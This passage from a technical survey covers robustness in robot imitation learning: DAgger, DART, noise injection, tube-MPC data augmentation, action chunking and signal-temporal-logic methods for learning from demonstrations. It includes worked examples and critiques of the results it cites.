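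Both rankings also come from tests that applied one perturbation at a time. If two perturbations acted independently, the share of success a policy keeps under both would be the product of the shares it keeps under each, so a policy that keeps 60% under one and 70% under the other would keep 42% under both. Fei and colleagues tested pairs of perturbations on OpenVLA-OFT, with 2,000 runs per pair, and it consistently kept less than this product. Their pairs did not include actuator faults.

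### How much the expert would have lost

A drop in success may mean that the policy is fragile, or that the perturbed task is harder for any controller. Testing the demonstrator on the same perturbed task can separate these causes. *Does Imitation Learning Preserve Temporal Robustness in Dexterous Manipulation?* (Enwerem, Baras and Belta, 2026) reports such a test in simulation. A humanoid robot picks up a parcel, turns it and inserts it into a receptacle with 10 mm of clearance on each side. The demonstrator is a scripted controller. The policy is a neural network trained on 297 of the demonstrator's runs, at half to twice the normal speed, and it receives the speed as an input.

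At normal speed, the expert and the learner both succeeded in all 100 runs. At double speed, the expert succeeded in 84 and the learner in 53. Only the movements after the grasp sped up, so the run shortened only from 14.1 to 10.2 seconds. The expert's result suggests that the faster task accounts for 16 of the 47 percentage points the learner lost. The other 31 points (95% confidence interval 18 to 44) are the gap between expert and learner. Double speed was within the range of the demonstrations, so the learner did not have to extrapolate.

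The equal scores at normal speed partly depended on luck in training. Two more networks, which differed only in their random initial parameters, succeeded in 70 and 62 runs at normal speed and in 36 and 14 at double speed. More demonstrations helped mainly at normal speed. Increasing them from 50 to 297 raised the first learner's success rate from 27% to 100% at normal speed, but only from 46% to 53% at double speed.

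At double speed, 35 of the first learner's 47 failures were misaligned insertions. Enwerem and colleagues then let the learner grasp the parcel and made the hand follow the expert's motion after that. The parcel never slipped out on the way to the receptacle, but only 64 of 100 runs succeeded, compared with 95 after the expert's grasp. Replacing the learner's later commands therefore closed only part of the gap. The experiment could not show whether the rest came from how the learner held the parcel or from the parcel's contact with the receptacle.

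### Safety during the run

All these success rates essentially measure whether the robot eventually finishes its task. In *LIBERO-MOR*, for instance, a run ends after at most 220 steps, so the success rate estimates the probability of satisfying $F_{[0,220]}\,\textit{done}$. A run still counts as a success if the arm knocks over a cup before finishing the task.

Two recent benchmarks check "always" and "until" requirements while the robot moves. They translate each formula into an automaton, a small state machine that reads the simulator's state at every step and registers a violation when it occurs. One formula used by Huang, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *SafeManip*, is

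$$G\big(\textit{grasped} \Rightarrow (\textit{stable}\;U\;\textit{released})\big),$$

which means that the robot must hold every object it grasps steadily until it releases it. A policy that grasps more often has more chances to violate this formula, so Huang and colleagues count violations per grasp. They tested seven models and found that higher task success did not necessarily mean safer execution.

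*ManiGuard* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 23,000 simulations, in which 6% to 21% of successful runs violated the safety specification. A policy can also appear safe because it does very little. Models without fine-tuning on the tasks appeared safe in 78% to 83% of runs, but violated the specification in 30% to 54% of the runs where they engaged with an object. Fine-tuning on demonstrations that satisfied the specification raised the share of runs that were both successful and safe from near zero to between 7.5% and 29.8%.

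For a specification that combines both requirements, the success rate is only an upper bound:

$$\Pr(F\,\textit{done} \wedge G\,\textit{safe}) = \Pr(F\,\textit{done})\,(1-v),$$

where $v$ is the share of successful runs that violate the "always" part. With a success rate of 60% and $v = 0.21$, the satisfaction probability is about 47%. Actuator faults may change $v$ as well as the success rate, but neither safety benchmark measures this. Huang and colleagues use standard tasks, and Peng and colleagues vary only the appearance and location of objects, the background and the instruction.

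## Training on recoveries from disturbances

A skilled operator makes few mistakes, so recordings of skilled work contain few corrections. In the driving example with unstable dynamics, every recorded pair has the deviation $x=0$ and the command $u=0$. A single pair recorded off the path, $x=0.1$ with $u=-0.02$, would reveal the expert's reaction $u=-0.2x$ and show that the clone, which never reacts, is wrong. Researchers collect such pairs by letting the learner make mistakes, by disturbing the expert, or by computing the corrections.

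### Asking the expert about the learner's states

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell proposed DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation", in the work that contains the linear bound $uT\epsilon$. It has these steps:

1. Train a first policy on ordinary demonstrations.
2. Run the policy, perhaps letting the expert choose some of the actions, and record the states it visits.
3. Ask the expert which action it would have taken in each of those states.
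4. Add the new pairs to the old ones, retrain the policy and return to step 2.

If the cloned driver drifts to $x=0.1$, the expert supplies $u=-0.02$, and the next clone has an example of steering back. The procedure also measures the disagreement rate that the linear bound requires.

*DART* (Laskey, Lee and colleagues, 2017) objects that labelling is tedious for people, that a half-trained policy can take a physical robot into dangerous states, and that repeated retraining requires a lot of computation.

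### Disturbing the expert's commands

In one method, the expert stays in control while a computer adds random noise to the commands. When the noise pushes the car off the path, the expert has to steer back, and the recording stores the command the expert intended.

To choose the noise, Laskey and colleagues start from a bound. Let $J$ be the learned policy's total action error over $T$ steps, with at most 1 per step. Let $p_\psi$ be the distribution of runs by the expert under noise setting $\psi$, and $p_R$ the distribution of runs by the learned policy. Then

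$$\Big|\,\mathbb{E}_{p_\psi}[J]-\mathbb{E}_{p_R}[J]\,\Big| \;\le\; T\sqrt{\tfrac12\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_R\,\|\,p_\psi)}.$$

The left side is the gap between the error on the training runs and the error in operation. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ. The proof bounds the gap by $T$ times the total variation distance between the distributions, then applies Pinsker's inequality.

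Without noise, a deterministic expert gives zero probability to every action except the one it chooses, so the divergence is infinite if the learned policy could ever choose a different action. Noise can make the divergence finite, but if actions are continuous, the learned policy must also be random. The gap can never exceed $T$, so the bound is informative only if the divergence is below 2.

The best noise setting depends on the final policy, which does not exist until the data are complete. DART therefore works in rounds:

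1. Collect demonstrations with the current noise, and train a policy $\hat\pi$ on all the data so far.
2. Compare $\hat\pi$ with the expert $\pi^*$ on held-out demonstrations, and estimate the covariance of its errors,
$$\hat\Sigma=\frac1T\,\mathbb{E}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\big(\hat\pi(s_t)-\pi^*(s_t)\big)\big(\hat\pi(s_t)-\pi^*(s_t)\big)^{\!\top}.$$
3. Rescale $\hat\Sigma$ so that $T\,\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)=\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is a guess at the final policy's total squared error.
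4. Use Gaussian noise with this covariance in the next round.

The noise is therefore strongest in the command directions where the learner errs most. For a robot with a short list of actions, such as the courier, step 2 estimates a slip rate, which is the share of moves on which the clone and the operator disagree.

On four simulated locomotion tasks, DART matched DAgger, while plain cloning fell behind on two. On the hardest task, a humanoid, DART's noise reduced the expert's reward during data collection by 5%, whereas the policies DAgger ran earned over 80% less than the expert. DART also needed a third of DAgger's computing time. In another test, four people taught a real robot to push objects aside and reach a mustard bottle. With 40 demonstrations per policy, cloning succeeded in 49% of attempts. DART succeeded in 79% when $\alpha$ was three times the measured error and in 72% when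 it was six times. The larger noise may have been too much for the demonstrators.

The method assumes that the expert performs well. In *Disturbance-injected Robust Imitation Learning with Task Achievement*, Tahara, Sasaki and colleagues (2022) trained a simulated excavator on both good runs and runs that dug too shallow. With noise injection alone, the policy dug reliably but too shallow. Weighting each run by how well it achieved the task brought the policy closest to the intended depth.

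### Clean labels and clean runs

The lower bounds of Simchowitz and colleagues came eight years after DART. In *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, Zhang and colleagues ask which changes to the data or the policy avoid the exponential growth. Their method needs only one round of data collection and does not adapt the noise to the learner. The expert works undisturbed in half of the demonstrations. In the other half, the robot executes $u+\sigma z$, where $u$ is the expert's command and $z$ is a random vector of length at most 1. The recording stores only $u$.

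Suppose that the expert's closed loop is stable in the incremental sense defined earlier, and that the dynamics, the expert and the learned policy are smooth. Let $D$ be the expected sum of squared deviations from the expert's run, with each step capped at 1, and let $E$ be the expected squared action error on the mixed demonstrations. Then

$$D \;\le\; C\,\frac{T}{\sigma^2}\,E$$

for some constant $C$, as long as $\sigma$ is below a limit set by the smoothness. The factor grows linearly with the length of the task, even if the dynamics are unstable without the expert. Random noise is enough because policy errors and injected noise both enter through the commands. The noise therefore provides the most data in the directions where policy errors would grow fastest.

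The undisturbed runs matter because random pushes that average to zero can still shift the average path of a nonlinear system, so a policy that learns only from disturbed runs may lack data on the path it should follow. Zhang and colleagues construct a case in which an error proportional to $\sigma^4$ remains, with high probability, for any algorithm that learns only from disturbed runs.

They tested the method on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. With $\sigma=1$, which changes each command by about 0.4 on a scale from −1 to 1, recording the noisy commands ruined performance, while recording the intended ones improved it. With enough noise, the method matched DAgger and DART. Once the data included enough disturbed runs, the share of undisturbed ones made little difference.

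On the simulated humanoid, plain random noise was more reliable than either older method. Poor runs by the learner hurt DAgger, and overly aggressive noise shaping hurt DART. Laskey and colleagues had found that unshaped noise performs badly, but their noise had a standard deviation of 1 in every command, more than twice the size of the perturbation above. This may explain part of the disagreement.

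### When chunks help and when they hurt

If the dynamics are stable without feedback, a policy can avoid exponential error growth without any new data by executing actions in chunks. Zhang and colleagues prove that $D$ is then at most a constant times the action error on ordinary demonstrations, regardless of the task's length. Their result requires the policy to be stable in the model it implicitly plans with, even if that model is wrong. The required chunk length grows only logarithmically with the stability constants.

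A one-dimensional example shows why. A policy observes the deviation $x$ once and sends a chunk of $\ell$ commands, assuming the deviation will shrink by a factor of 0.7 per step. The commands are $\kappa x$, $0.7\kappa x$, $0.49\kappa x$ and so on. The table gives the factor by which each chunk multiplies the deviation when the true dynamics are $x_{t+1}=\alpha x_t+u_t$.

| Actions per chunk | Stable dynamics: $\alpha=0.9$, $\kappa=+0.2$ | Unstable dynamics: $\alpha=1.1$, $\kappa=-0.2$ |
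|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| 4 | 1.07 | 0.85 |
| 8 | 0.80 | 1.10 |
| 16 | 0.37 | 2.30 |

With the stable dynamics, a long enough chunk of actions makes up for a reaction in the wrong direction. With the unstable dynamics, the policy reacts in the right direction, but the planned correction is too weak. If the policy acts one step at a time, it can observe the remaining deviation and correct again, whereas during a long chunk that deviation grows unobserved.

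The second column explains why chunking was disastrous on HalfCheetah, which, unlike position-controlled robot arms, has no low-level controller to stabilise it between observations. On a simulated tool-hanging task with position control, executing slightly longer chunks greatly increased success, but predicting long chunks and executing only the first action did not. The demonstrator was a deterministic policy with full access to the state, so human pauses cannot explain the gain. However, Goyal's measurements suggest that deviations rarely shrink clearly in simulated manipulation.

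### Copying a controller built for a known disturbance

Model predictive control plans several steps ahead at each moment, executes the first action and then plans again. The tube version also takes a set $W$ that contains every disturbance the designer expects. It plans a nominal path $\bar x_t$ with commands $\bar u_t$ and corrects deviations from it by

$$u_t=\bar u_t+K(x_t-\bar x_t).$$

The tube is a region around the nominal path that the system cannot leave while the disturbances stay in $W$. For the car with $\alpha=1.1$, $K=-0.2$ and pushes of at most 0.01 m, the tube extends 0.1 m to each side, because $0.9\times0.1+0.01=0.1$. The planner keeps the nominal path at least that far from the edge of the road.

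*Efficient Deep Learning of Robust Policies from MPC* (Tagliabue and How, 2023) uses the tube to generate training data. At each step of a demonstration, the method picks states on the boundary of a box around the tube and computes the matching commands from the formula, without disturbing the robot or querying the planner again. For the car, this adds $x=0.1$ with $u=-0.02$ and $x=-0.1$ with $u=0.02$.

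They tested this on a simulated multirotor flying a figure of eight for 7 seconds. The wind force was 25% to 30% of the multirotor's weight, and they had designed the tube for up to 35%. A run succeeded if the multirotor never violated a state limit, which is an "always" specification.

| Training data | Cloning | DAgger |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations in still air | 0% | 97.6% |
| Same, plus computed states from 5% of the tube's width | 53.5% | 83.3% |
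| Demonstrations in random wind | 98.7% | 99.1% |
| Still air, plus computed states from the whole tube | 99.9% | 100% |

The methods in the second and fourth rows both use 16 computed states per step, so the difference comes from how far these states lie from the path. The whole-tube method first reached 100% after one demonstration, while training in random wind took 15 to 20.

The guarantee holds for the original controller, which the network only approximates. If the network's command is off by up to 0.005 m per step, the car's total disturbance can reach 0.015 m, and the tube must extend 0.15 m to each side.

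Tagliabue and How trained a policy on one simulated demonstration, and it kept a real multirotor flying in the wind from a row of leaf blowers. In *Aerobatic maneuvers in insect-scale flapping-wing aerial robots*, Hsiao, Tagliabue and colleagues (2025) trained a two-layer network in a similar way, fine-tuned it with DAgger, and used it to fly a 750-milligram robot. During repeated sharp turns, the robot's typical position error was about 2.9 cm in still air. The error rose to 4.6 cm in a wind of 1.6 m/s, and to 4.7 cm when the experimenters introduced a 33% error into the conversion from commands to forces, but the robot completed the manoeuvre in both cases. Because the policy also used external cameras and a filter that estimated disturbances, the simulated comparison is better evidence for the value of the tube data itself.

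### Corrections without a model

Without an accurate model of their robot, Ke, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Grasping with Chopsticks*, added small random changes to the recorded states and reused the recorded actions as the corrections. This works when an action is a target pose, because the same target brings the arm back from any nearby position. If an action is a force, the same method can teach the policy to ignore deviations. For the unstable car, for example, it would pair the state $x=0.1$ with the action $u=0$.

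Across three small objects, cloning succeeded in 44% of attempts, and the synthetic corrections raised the success rate to 72%. Switching to the nearest recorded examples whenever the robot strayed far from the data raised the rate to 80%, close to the human operator's 83%. The corrections also improved cloned policies in simulated control tasks, perhaps because they make the policy smoother.

### Noise that is unsafe near people

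DAgger is a poor choice near people because it runs a partly trained policy. DART leaves the expert in control but adds noise to the expert's actions, and even small noise can hinder delicate work. When Ke and colleagues added noise that almost always moved each joint by less than 0.35 degrees, the operator's success rate fell by 18% and collecting the data took 43% longer.

The policy model also affects how much noise DART injects. Suppose a demonstrator passes an obstacle on the left (−1) or on the right (+1) equally often. A model that can predict only one action learns the average, 0, and is wrong by 1 every time, so DART injects noise with a standard deviation of 1. *Bayesian Disturbance Injection* (Oh, Sasaki and colleagues, 2021) keeps the noise small by learning the noise level together with a policy that can represent several possible actions. On a real arm that swept objects off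 a table, this policy succeeded in 91% of trials, compared with 51% for the same kind of policy trained without injected noise.

Even small noise does not guarantee safety, because Gaussian noise has no upper limit and the algorithm sets its level from the policy's error without accounting for how close people are. A team can cap the noise and record the disturbed runs in an empty room, or it can avoid physical noise by using computed corrections.

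Sun, Simchowitz and Song (2026), in *Beyond Validation Loss*, train a generative model on pairs of observations and actions instead of adding physical noise. They then train the policy on equal amounts of real and generated pairs. Generating both together keeps the action suited to the observation. A competing method that changed only the actions lowered average success on some tasks, whereas joint generation maintained or improved it. Joint generation also preserved the policy's chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts from the same start, which ordinary training tended to reduce. These comparisons do not measure tolerance of disturbances, and because the generator also learns from the demonstrations, it is unlikely to produce recoveries that no demonstrator showed. Joint generation required too much computation for large-scale training, so Sun and colleagues changed only the actions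 there.

### Disturbances larger than any recorded

A network has to extrapolate when it meets deviations outside those recorded. This hurt performance in the multirotor experiments, where cloning reached only 53.5% with computed states from a narrow part of the tube.

Demonstrations that cover a wider range of deviations help only where the expert can recover. Suppose the car's steering command cannot exceed 0.03 m per step. The expert can still handle pushes of 0.01 m, but under constant pushes of 0.02 m its command reaches the limit at step 14, the deviation keeps growing, and the car leaves the road at step 35. A perfect copy of this expert would also leave the road, so fixing the problem requires a better expert or a stronger actuator.

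### When the recorded correction is wrong

A recorded correction is right for the dynamics in which the expert made it. DART's bound assumes the same dynamics in training and operation. The transition probabilities therefore cancel in the divergence, and the bound does not cover changes in them.

A tube can handle a moderate change in dynamics if the designer treats the mismatch as a disturbance. If the car's steering delivers only 80% of each command, the tube must widen from 0.1 m to 0.17 m. At 50%, a constant push makes the deviation grow without limit, so no finite tube exists.

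With a larger change in the dynamics, the correction can increase the error. This happens with the two systems that have identical demonstrations, where each expert's reaction would increase the error in the other system. More recordings from one system would only train the policy to make that mistake more consistently. Recordings from both would contain opposite commands for the same state, and a policy that receives only the current state has no way to determine which command applies.

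## Using temporal specifications when learning from demonstrations

A recorded correction contains the expert's action but not its purpose. If the dynamics change and that action stops working, the learner needs the purpose to find a better action. In a temporal specification, the designer states this purpose explicitly as requirements that every run must satisfy. The demonstrations show at least one way to satisfy them.

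### Ranking demonstrations by their margins

*Learning from Demonstrations using Signal Temporal Logic* (Puranic, Deshmukh and Nikolaidis, 2021) uses signal temporal logic (STL) formulas to evaluate demonstrations. Its method, LfD-STL, takes a handful of demonstrations, some of which may be failures, and a list of STL requirements. Hard requirements, such as never hitting an obstacle, take priority over soft ones, such as arriving early. The designer arranges the $n$ requirements in a graph, with arrows from higher to lower priority. The weight of requirement $\varphi_i$ is $n$ minus the number of requirements that come before it in the graph.

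For example, if "avoid obstacles" comes first, "reach the goal" second and "arrive early" third, the weights are 3, 2 and 1. A softmax function turns them into shares $w_i$ of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The score of a demonstration $\xi$ is

$$r_\xi = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,\rho(\varphi_i,\xi,0).$$

The method first rescales the margins to similar ranges, so that a requirement measured in miles per hour does not outweigh one measured in degrees.

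On the walkway, this score is higher for the fragile route. Both of the courier's routes have a margin of 0.5 for not falling and 0.5 for reaching the goal. If the margin for early arrival is the number of spare moves divided by 15, route A, with 5 spare moves, scores 0.485, and route B, with 3, scores 0.473. Route B is much safer when the robot slips, but the margins do not reflect this because they come from undisturbed recordings.

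### From scores to a policy

LfD-STL turns the scores into rewards and then trains a policy on them:

1. If a demonstration with $L$ states satisfies the requirements, its $l$-th state gets the reward $\frac{l}{L}\,r_\xi$. The rewards therefore rise towards the goal.
2. If a demonstration breaks a hard requirement, its negative score goes only to the states where the violation happened.
3. The method sorts the demonstrations by score, multiplies the rewards of each by its rank (the best has the highest number), adds them up and normalises the result.
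4. A reinforcement learning algorithm maximises these rewards. At each step, it also adds the margins of the run so far for the hard requirements, and it ends the episode as soon as the run breaks one of them.

Multiplying rewards by rank can exaggerate small differences in score. When the two courier routes are the only data, route A's rewards count double, although its score is only 0.012 higher.

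The rewards can also make lingering near the goal more valuable than reaching it. Suppose $L=10$, $r_\xi=1$, the discount factor is 0.8, and the episode ends at the goal. From the ninth state, entering the goal earns 1, while moving back and forth between the eighth and ninth states forever earns $(0.8+0.8\times0.9)/(1-0.8^2)\approx4.2$. The problem disappears if the robot keeps collecting the goal's reward after it arrives, which is worth $1/(1-0.8)=5$. The policies in the experiments usually reached their goals, but anyone who reimplements the method should check for this problem.

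The added margins make lingering even more attractive. LfD-STL adds the margin itself to the reward, so a robot that stays safe collects more reward the longer the run lasts. Puranic and colleagues compare the margins to potential-based reward shaping, which leaves the best policy unchanged, but that technique adds the discounted change in some quantity from one state to the next.

### What the correction for slips changes

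The original version assumes exact sensing and actuation. Puranic, Deshmukh and Nikolaidis, in *Learning From Demonstrations Using Signal Temporal Logic in Stochastic and Continuous Domains*, extended the method, and Puranic gives the details in his dissertation. The robot executes the commanded action with probability $1-p$ and otherwise a different one, chosen uniformly. A demonstration with $L$ states has $L-1$ transitions, so the chance of repeating it without a slip is $(1-p)^{L-1}$. The method divides the score by this chance:

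$$\hat r_\xi = \frac{r_\xi}{(1-p)^{L-1}}.$$

With $p=0.2$ and $L=10$, the score grows by a factor of $1/0.8^9\approx7.5$. This increase is meant to draw the robot more strongly towards the demonstrated path when slips are common.

However, multiplying a whole reward function by a positive number does not change which policy is best, as Puranic proves in a later chapter. If there is only one demonstration, or if all have the same length, the factor cancels when the method normalises the rewards.

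The factor matters when demonstrations differ in length. Route A has 11 states and route B has 13, so at $p=0.2$ their factors are 9.3 and 14.6. This favours route B, the safer route, but only because it is longer. A recording of route A with two pauses would have the same factor as route B. Route A still gets larger rewards at the goal because of the ranking.

The same proof covers adding a constant to every reward, but only if runs never end. In LfD-STL, runs end at the goal or at a violation, so a constant bonus per step favours longer runs. Normalising rewards by subtraction may therefore cause harm that normalising by division does not.

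The slip model also spreads rewards to neighbouring states. A state on a good demonstration gets $(1-p)\frac{l}{L}\hat r_\xi$, and a state that the robot could have reached by a wrong action gets $p/(N-1)$ times as much. The dissertation defines $N$ as the number of remaining actions, but the probabilities sum to 1 only if $N$ counts all actions. The courier has five actions, so with $N=5$ and $p=0.2$, each of the four wrong actions has probability 0.05 and together they total 0.2. With $N=4$ they would total 0.27, and all five probabilities would sum to 1.07.

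Along the edge row, one of these neighbouring states is "fallen", so the formula gives a fall one twentieth of the intended cell's reward. Puranic acknowledges that bad states can get positive rewards and relies on the reinforcement learning step to compensate.

That step can also provide most of the tolerance to slips. The algorithm trains in an environment where actions can slip, so it can learn what to do after landing in the wrong cell and which cells to avoid because a slip there ends the run.

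### The slippery grid

Puranic tested the method on a five-by-five grid with 20% slips. One user provided four demonstrations by clicking on cells, without knowing that the robot might land elsewhere. In 100 trials, the trained policy reached the goal about 81% of the time. If the start and the goal are in opposite corners, as in one of the dissertation's examples, the shortest route takes 8 moves, and the robot has only a 17% chance of making them all without a slip. The policy must have coped with slips in most of its successful runs.

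The baseline, maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning, needed about 300 near-optimal demonstrations to infer rewards under the same conditions, and it still gave a positive reward to a cell with an obstacle. But LfD-STL had more information, because its formulas already described the goal and the obstacles. Puranic also compares the inferred rewards but gives no success rate for the baseline on this grid. A closer comparison would be with a policy trained on the formulas alone, which would show how much the demonstrations add.

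The 81% arrival rate is hard to judge without knowing the best rate any policy can achieve on this grid. It would be nearly optimal if the best rate were 82%, but far from optimal if it were 99%. A planner could compute the best rate exactly, since the grid has 25 cells and the slip probabilities are known. The 81% also has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 72% to 87%, and it counts arrivals rather than runs that satisfy every requirement. Puranic and colleagues check the requirements only empirically and do not prove that the policy satisfies them.

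LfD-STL needs a value for $p$, and Puranic suggests two ways to estimate it. The user can mark the parts of a demonstration that did not go as intended, or a robot can replay the demonstration while the system counts unfamiliar states. The count can overestimate $p$, because after a single slip the robot may visit many unfamiliar states before it returns to familiar ones.

For continuous states, the method samples nearby states from a Gaussian distribution centred on each recorded state and fits a neural network to their rewards. In a simulated driving task with eight demonstrations, two of them failures, the resulting rewards matched the positions of the goal and the obstacles. Puranic does not report how often a policy trained on these rewards satisfied the requirements.

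### Learning the priorities from the demonstrations

Ranking many requirements by hand is tedious, so Puranic extended LfD-STL to infer the ranking. For each demonstration, the new method draws an arrow from one requirement to another if the first requirement's margin is larger by at least some threshold. It then averages the arrows over all demonstrations, letting opposite arrows cancel. The result, called a performance graph, replaces the designer's graph.

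On the grid with 20% slips, this version succeeded in 80% of trials, compared with 81% for the hand-made graph. On a simulated industrial robot, half of the 30 demonstrations failed, but the policy succeeded in 79% of trials with one learning algorithm and 90% with another. With hand-designed rewards, the same algorithms succeeded in 81% and 93% of trials.

A performance graph ranks requirements by how well the demonstrators met them, which may differ from how much the demonstrators cared about them. If a nervous driver stays far below the speed limit but often drifts towards the kerb, the graph ranks the speed limit above staying on the road. In a study with 146 participants, the inferred rankings of three driving requirements differed from the participants' own rankings in about 48% of positions, compared with 66% for random rankings.

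### Improving on the demonstrations

LfD-STL fixes its rewards before training, so they cannot benefit from anything the robot discovers later. Puranic, Deshmukh and Nikolaidis (2023), in *Signal Temporal Logic-Guided Apprenticeship Learning*, close this loop. The algorithm keeps a collection of its best runs, which at first contains the demonstrations. It infers rewards from the collection, trains a policy on them, adds better runs and repeats. The score that decides which runs are better is

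$$\sum_i \rho_i \;-\; \lambda\sum_{i<j}|\rho_i-\rho_j|, \qquad 0\le\lambda<1,$$

where $\rho_i$ is the margin for requirement $i$. Of two runs with margins (3, 0, 1) and (2, 1, 1), the score prefers the second for any positive $\lambda$, because its margins are more even.

With two requirements, the score approaches $2\min(\rho_1,\rho_2)$ as $\lambda$ approaches 1. That is twice the margin of "$\varphi_1$ and $\varphi_2$", so a positive score would mean that the run satisfies both. The experiments used values from 0.3 to 0.9, at which a large margin on one requirement can outweigh a failure on the other. At $\lambda=0.3$, a run with margins of 1 and −0.5 scores 0.05, and a run with margins of 0.02 and 0.02 scores only 0.04, although only the second run satisfies both requirements.

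Puranic proves that the collection's average score rises whenever the algorithm accepts a better batch of runs. This does not imply that the probability of satisfying the specification rises, because the score is a sum of margins and the collection leaves out the bad runs.

The simulated tasks used only five demonstrations each. In the door-opening task, three of the five demonstrations succeeded, and the trained policy succeeded in all 100 tests. In a navigation task, the policy reached the goal in 98% of tests but had a mean hazard cost of 28%, even though one of the formulas prohibited entering hazards. The random layouts sometimes made hazards impossible to avoid. The simulators contain some noise, but these tests did not vary the size of the actuation error, so they do not show how quickly performance would fall as that error grew.

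### Turning the formula into a training loss

A designer can also put the formula directly into the loss of an imitation learner. Innes and Ramamoorthy (2020), in *Elaborating on Learned Demonstrations with Temporal Logic Specifications*, train a network that receives the start, the goal and the positions of objects, and outputs the parameters of a smooth path. The training loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{imitation}} + \eta\,\mathcal{L}_{\varphi}.$$

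The first term is the average distance from the demonstrated path, and $\eta$ sets how much the formula counts. The second term resembles the robustness margin but measures violation. An inequality $a\le b$ costs $\max(a-b,0)$, and minimum and maximum swap places, so "always" takes the largest cost and "eventually" the smallest. Because gradient descent works better on smooth functions, the method replaces the minimum with

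$$\min\nolimits_\gamma(x_1,\dots,x_n) = -\gamma\ln\sum_i e^{-x_i/\gamma}$$

and the maximum with a similar expression.

Innes and Ramamoorthy state that a loss of zero guarantees satisfaction as $\gamma$ approaches 0. At $\gamma=0.005$, the value they use in their experiments, the guarantee can fail. For example, if a path of 100 points should eventually enter a region but every point is 0.02 outside it, the smoothed loss is about −0.003, as if the path had entered.

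Their loss for "until" is also weaker than the usual definition. In one of their examples, a robot must not tip a cup until it is close to a bowl. A robot that never tips the cup and never approaches the bowl has zero loss before smoothing, although the standard "until" requires it to get close eventually. Adding "eventually close to the bowl" as a separate requirement fixes this.

Satisfying the formula for the training inputs does not ensure that the network will satisfy it for new ones. During training, an adversarial search therefore changes each input by up to 0.01 in the direction that most increases the violation, and the network trains on the changed input. The table gives the average loss $\mathcal{L}_\varphi$ on 20 new inputs per task, in a square with sides of length 1:

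| Requirement | Imitation only | With the formula | With adversarial search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay 0.1 away from an object | 0.0605 | 0.0272 | 0.0192 |
| Visit two points | 0.1390 | 0.0413 | 0.0369 |
| Stay within a band | 0.0286 | 0.0022 | 0.0002 |
| Keep below a speed limit | 0.0089 | 0.0070 | 0.0069 |

The formula accounts for most of the improvement. The search helps most with the band requirement, perhaps because the training data rarely violated it. The losses do not reach zero, and an average loss does not measure how many paths violate the formula.

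The search varies the positions of objects but not the motor actions. Because the loss does not reward extra distance, a path with zero loss may lie exactly on the boundary of what the formula allows, where any actuation error could cause a violation. If the designer knows that the robot stays within $\delta$ of its planned path, they can compensate by training with a required distance of $0.1+\delta$. The method does not provide $\delta$, which depends on the low-level controller that tracks the path.

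### Returning to the right stage after a disturbance

Suppose a robot has to fill a cup at a tap and carry it to a table. If somebody knocks the cup and spills the water on the way, a policy that only follows the demonstrated path delivers an empty cup. In *Temporal Logic Imitation*, Wang, Figueroa and colleagues (2023) trace such failures to a mismatch between the continuous policy and the discrete plan behind the demonstration. They describe the plan in terms of modes, which in this example could be "cup empty", "cup full" and "cup delivered". After the spill, the robot is back in the "cup empty" mode and has to return to the tap.

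The motion policy for each mode needs mode invariance, which means that the motion does not leave the mode by accident, for instance by tilting the full cup, and goal reachability, which means that it eventually reaches the next mode in the plan. Wang, Figueroa and colleagues prove that policies with both properties can carry out any discrete plan that an LTL formula specifies. They conclude that the robot will succeed despite disturbances to its motion within a mode and disturbances that move it to a different mode.

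This guarantee suits temporary disturbances, but a persistent actuation error can invalidate either property. Suppose a policy reduces the robot's distance to its target by a tenth at every step, but a biased motor adds 0.01 m each time. Like the car with $k=0.9$, the robot then settles 0.1 m from its target. If the next mode begins only within 0.05 m of the target, the robot never reaches that mode. To keep the guarantee, the designer would have to prove invariance and reachability with the bias included.

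Recovery also helps more with "eventually" than with other requirements. If each attempt to deliver the water succeeds independently with probability 0.5, the robot succeeds within five attempts 97% of the time, but a deadline may leave time for only one. And if the specification includes "never spill", a single spill violates it, even if the robot recovers afterward.

### Adversarial training and online adaptation

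*Semi-Supervised Trajectory-Feedback Controller Synthesis for Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Leung and Pavone, 2022) includes a disturbance in the dynamics model. The next state is $f(s_t,u_t,d_t)$, where $u_t$ is the command and $d_t$ is a random disturbance from a given distribution. Additive actuation noise fits this form if $d_t$ is added to the command.

The controller is a recurrent network, so its actions can depend on what has already happened in the run. An adversarial procedure alternates between searching for cases where the controller violates the formula and retraining on them. A few human demonstrations keep the behaviour natural and guide the search for good parameters. In the experiments, adding demonstrations worked better than only optimising the controller to satisfy the formula.

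The trained network can still fail for some starting states, environments or disturbances, so the system adjusts it by gradient steps when it predicts a violation of the specification during operation. Leung and Pavone report cases where this made violating runs satisfy the specification, but they do not claim a formal guarantee.

The prediction depends on the model $f$. Suppose a car travelling at 10 m/s can normally brake at 5 m/s², so it stops within 10 m. If worn brakes halve that deceleration, it needs 20 m. With an obstacle 15 m ahead, a system that still models the brakes at 5 m/s² predicts a safe stop and does not adjust the controller. More gradient steps would not help until the system updated its model of the brakes.

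### Probabilities inside the formula

When the distribution of disturbances is known, a designer can make the tolerated risk part of the specification. A stochastic temporal logic replaces a predicate such as $\mu(s_t)\ge0$ with a chance constraint,

$$\Pr\big(\mu(s_t)\ge0\big)\ge1-\delta,$$

and combines such constraints with the usual temporal operators. The learner then looks for a policy that resembles the demonstrations as closely as possible among those that meet the constraints.

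A specification is weaker with "always" outside the probability ("at every step, the probability of staying in the lane is at least 0.99") than with "always" inside it ("the probability of staying in the lane at every step is at least 0.99"). Suppose a car crosses a lane marking with probability 0.01 at each of 100 steps, independently. It satisfies the first specification, but its probability of staying in the lane at every step is only $0.99^{100}\approx0.37$.

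To guarantee 95% for the whole run, the designer can divide the allowed risk of 0.05 equally among the 100 steps, which gives $\delta=0.0005$. This works even if the disturbances at different steps are related, because the probability of at least one violation is at most the sum of the individual probabilities. But it can be much stricter than necessary if a single gust causes violations at many consecutive steps, since the sum counts that gust many times.

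Such a guarantee covers actuation error if the distribution includes it, but no longer applies if real errors are more frequent than in the distribution. The guarantee also has to hold for the learned policy that is run, so a network that only approximates a policy satisfying the constraints needs a separate check.

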